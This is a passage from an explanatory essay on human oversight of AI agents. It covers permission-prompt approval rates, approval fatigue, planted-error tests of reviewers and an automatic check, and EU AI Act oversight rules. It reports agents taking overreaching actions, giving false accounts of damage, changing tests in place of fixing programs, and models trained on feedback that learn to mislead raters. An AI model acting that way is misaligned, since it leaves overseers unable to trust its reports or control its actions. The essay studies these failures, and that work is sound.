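| Arrangement | People | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions carried out | Approval rate when asked about overreaching actions |
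|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40% | 40% |
| Model decides some, person the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 46% | 46% |
| Person sets rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 60% | 67% |

Yan preregistered a comparison of how many overreaching actions each arrangement blocked. People who set rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer than people who decided every action, and this difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the 14.5-point gap between the rules and the model's review did not. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the rules group, which weakens the random assignment.

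The approval rates in the last column are exploratory and harder to compare. People who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see prompts about it, so the prompts went to the more permissive people. But that can't explain why 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead, because that percentage is out of all overreaching actions, including the ones that "never" rules blocked.

People could settle these decisions in advance, but for 114 of their 140 rules they chose to have the assistant ask them. When it asked, they usually said yes. They said yes more often than people who had set no rules, but the experiment doesn't show why.

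Too many prompts can hardly be the main reason people approved overreaching actions, since the whole session took about 11 minutes. In the second group, the model had already cleared eight of the necessary actions, which left ten prompts. Seven of those were for overreaching actions, and people still approved them 46% of the time.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Between 84% and 100% of the people asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% to 48% let it post publicly that they were travelling. People may welcome an action outside the assigned task, such as an offer of $12 travel insurance they hadn't thought of. The study is therefore better evidence that prompts don't keep an agent to its task than that people approve actions they would regret.

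### Approval fatigue

Programmers who use agents at work answer far more permission requests than these participants did. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that stopping every ten seconds to click something defeated the purpose of working faster.

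About 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain wider privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible use of limited attention if people do it. But these are self-reports from volunteers, and someone who approves requests without looking may not notice which ones she has stopped reading.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%, and took it as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively.

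An approval rate alone can't show how carefully users check commands. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of all commands. The 3% that users reject might include every dangerous command or none. The company also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work. They may think harder about plans, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

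A prompt may also lack the information that an attentive user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or being open to such misuse. A prompt typically shows the text of a command but not its effects. However carefully a user reads the prompt for a routine command to build a program, she can't see that a malicious component will copy her login key when the command runs.

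The agent's own account may not help much either. In 68% of the reports that showed how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account. People chose to report these incidents, so the figures don't show how common such failures are.

Zhong and colleagues propose showing people the effects instead. Their system holds an agent's changes to files in a temporary layer until the user accepts them, and lets the agent inspect and undo them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes waited for the user's decision. The system makes deleted files recoverable, but it can't undo a password leak. The tests also didn't measure how many bad changes people would notice in the final review.

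### Planting errors to see who catches them

To learn whether reviewers catch dangerous actions, someone has to know which actions are dangerous. One way is to plant some. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. The company also ran the same commands past its automatic check, a model that decides whether an action may go ahead. The published totals give this breakdown:

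| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The automatic check blocked 89% of the commands. Testers caught six of the 116 it missed, fewer than the roughly 16 expected if their catches had been independent of the check's. Blocking every command that either a tester or the check flagged would therefore have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the check alone.

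Testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, although people who get through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start.

The 13.6% figure may be too low for ordinary users. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not harm their own files. Anthropic was also promoting the automatic check that it compared them with. An earlier version of that check missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions from Anthropic staff's sessions, and the company acknowledged then that switching to it could be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. But the test does show that a prompt can protect hardly anyone even when nearly everyone clicks on it, at least when the reviewers have little to lose.

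An organisation could run the same kind of test on its own reviewers and use the result to estimate what they miss. If reviewers are as good at catching real errors as planted ones,

estimated number of real errors = real errors caught / share of planted errors caught

Suppose a reviewer catches 10 of 40 planted errors and, in the same batch, finds 5 real ones. Her catch rate is 25%, so there were probably about 20 real errors, of which she missed 15. With only 40 planted errors, though, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 41%, which would put the number of real errors between 12 and 39. The full range is wider, because chance also affects how many of the real errors she finds.

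Planting errors to test reviewers works only if the errors resemble real ones. A reviewer may catch a command that deletes a whole disk but miss one that deletes the wrong folder, so a test that plants only obvious errors would overstate her skill. Planting many errors also makes them more common than usual, and people searching pictures for tools missed far fewer when tools were common. Frequent errors could help keep reviewers alert, but their catch rate may be higher during the test than on an ordinary day. The planted actions also have to be harmless if approved, which is why the testers saw only a changed prompt and nothing dangerous ever ran.

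### When training rewards approval

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters can't always tell whether an answer is right, training will also reward answers that only look right. By contrast, nobody adjusted Meehl's formulas to please their readers. Researchers fitted a parole formula to what prisoners did after release, and a score of 7 looked the same whether it was right or wrong.

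Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 750 of them right. A rater approves all the right answers and 100 of the wrong ones. Further training then makes the wrong answers more convincing without correcting any, so she now approves 200 of them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Answers the rater approves | 85% | 95% |
| Wrong answers she catches | 60% | 20% |
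| Approved answers that are right | 88% | 79% |

The rater's approval has become a worse guide to whether an answer is right, but a developer who looked only at approval would conclude that the model had improved by ten points. Wen and colleagues (2024) found this kind of effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were right, but not better at the tasks, so people accepted more wrong answers.

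Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that agents could make this worse. An overseer who is tired of prompts approves actions without reading them, and if those approvals become training data, the next model will learn from them. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't measure this feedback loop. They cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that affirmed them too readily, which suggests that people's preferences are a poor guide to correctness.

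Training of this kind would undermine several ways of checking. A reviewer who picks out answers that look wrong will find fewer errors as wrong answers come to look right. Questioning a model until it contradicts itself, as the successful participants did, will fail if the model is consistently wrong. Planted errors will overstate a reviewer's catch rate if they are cruder than the errors that survive training. Random checks against an independent source are less affected because they don't depend on how an answer looks. But the source has to be out of the model's reach, since the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected include agents that changed a program's tests instead of fixing the program.

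### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or exam marking. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

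These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Many coding agents and personal assistants will probably fall outside the high-risk category.

Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind describe what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. The evidence on automation bias supports this objection, since neither the physicians' 20-hour course nor the warnings to the sentence raters prevented it.

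They would rather change the work, with developers building in pauses at important decisions and helping overseers keep track of what an agent is doing. They think employers should rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue, and give them regular practice at the underlying task. These proposals draw on decades of research on automation, but the paper doesn't test them on people who supervise agents. People in the experiment on meals disliked being made to stop and think, so users might switch such pauses off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command.

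Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A company could test whether its oversight works by planting errors and comparing its overseers' results with those of the system running alone. Without such a test, the company can't tell from a log whether an overseer who approved 97% of an agent's actions read them.
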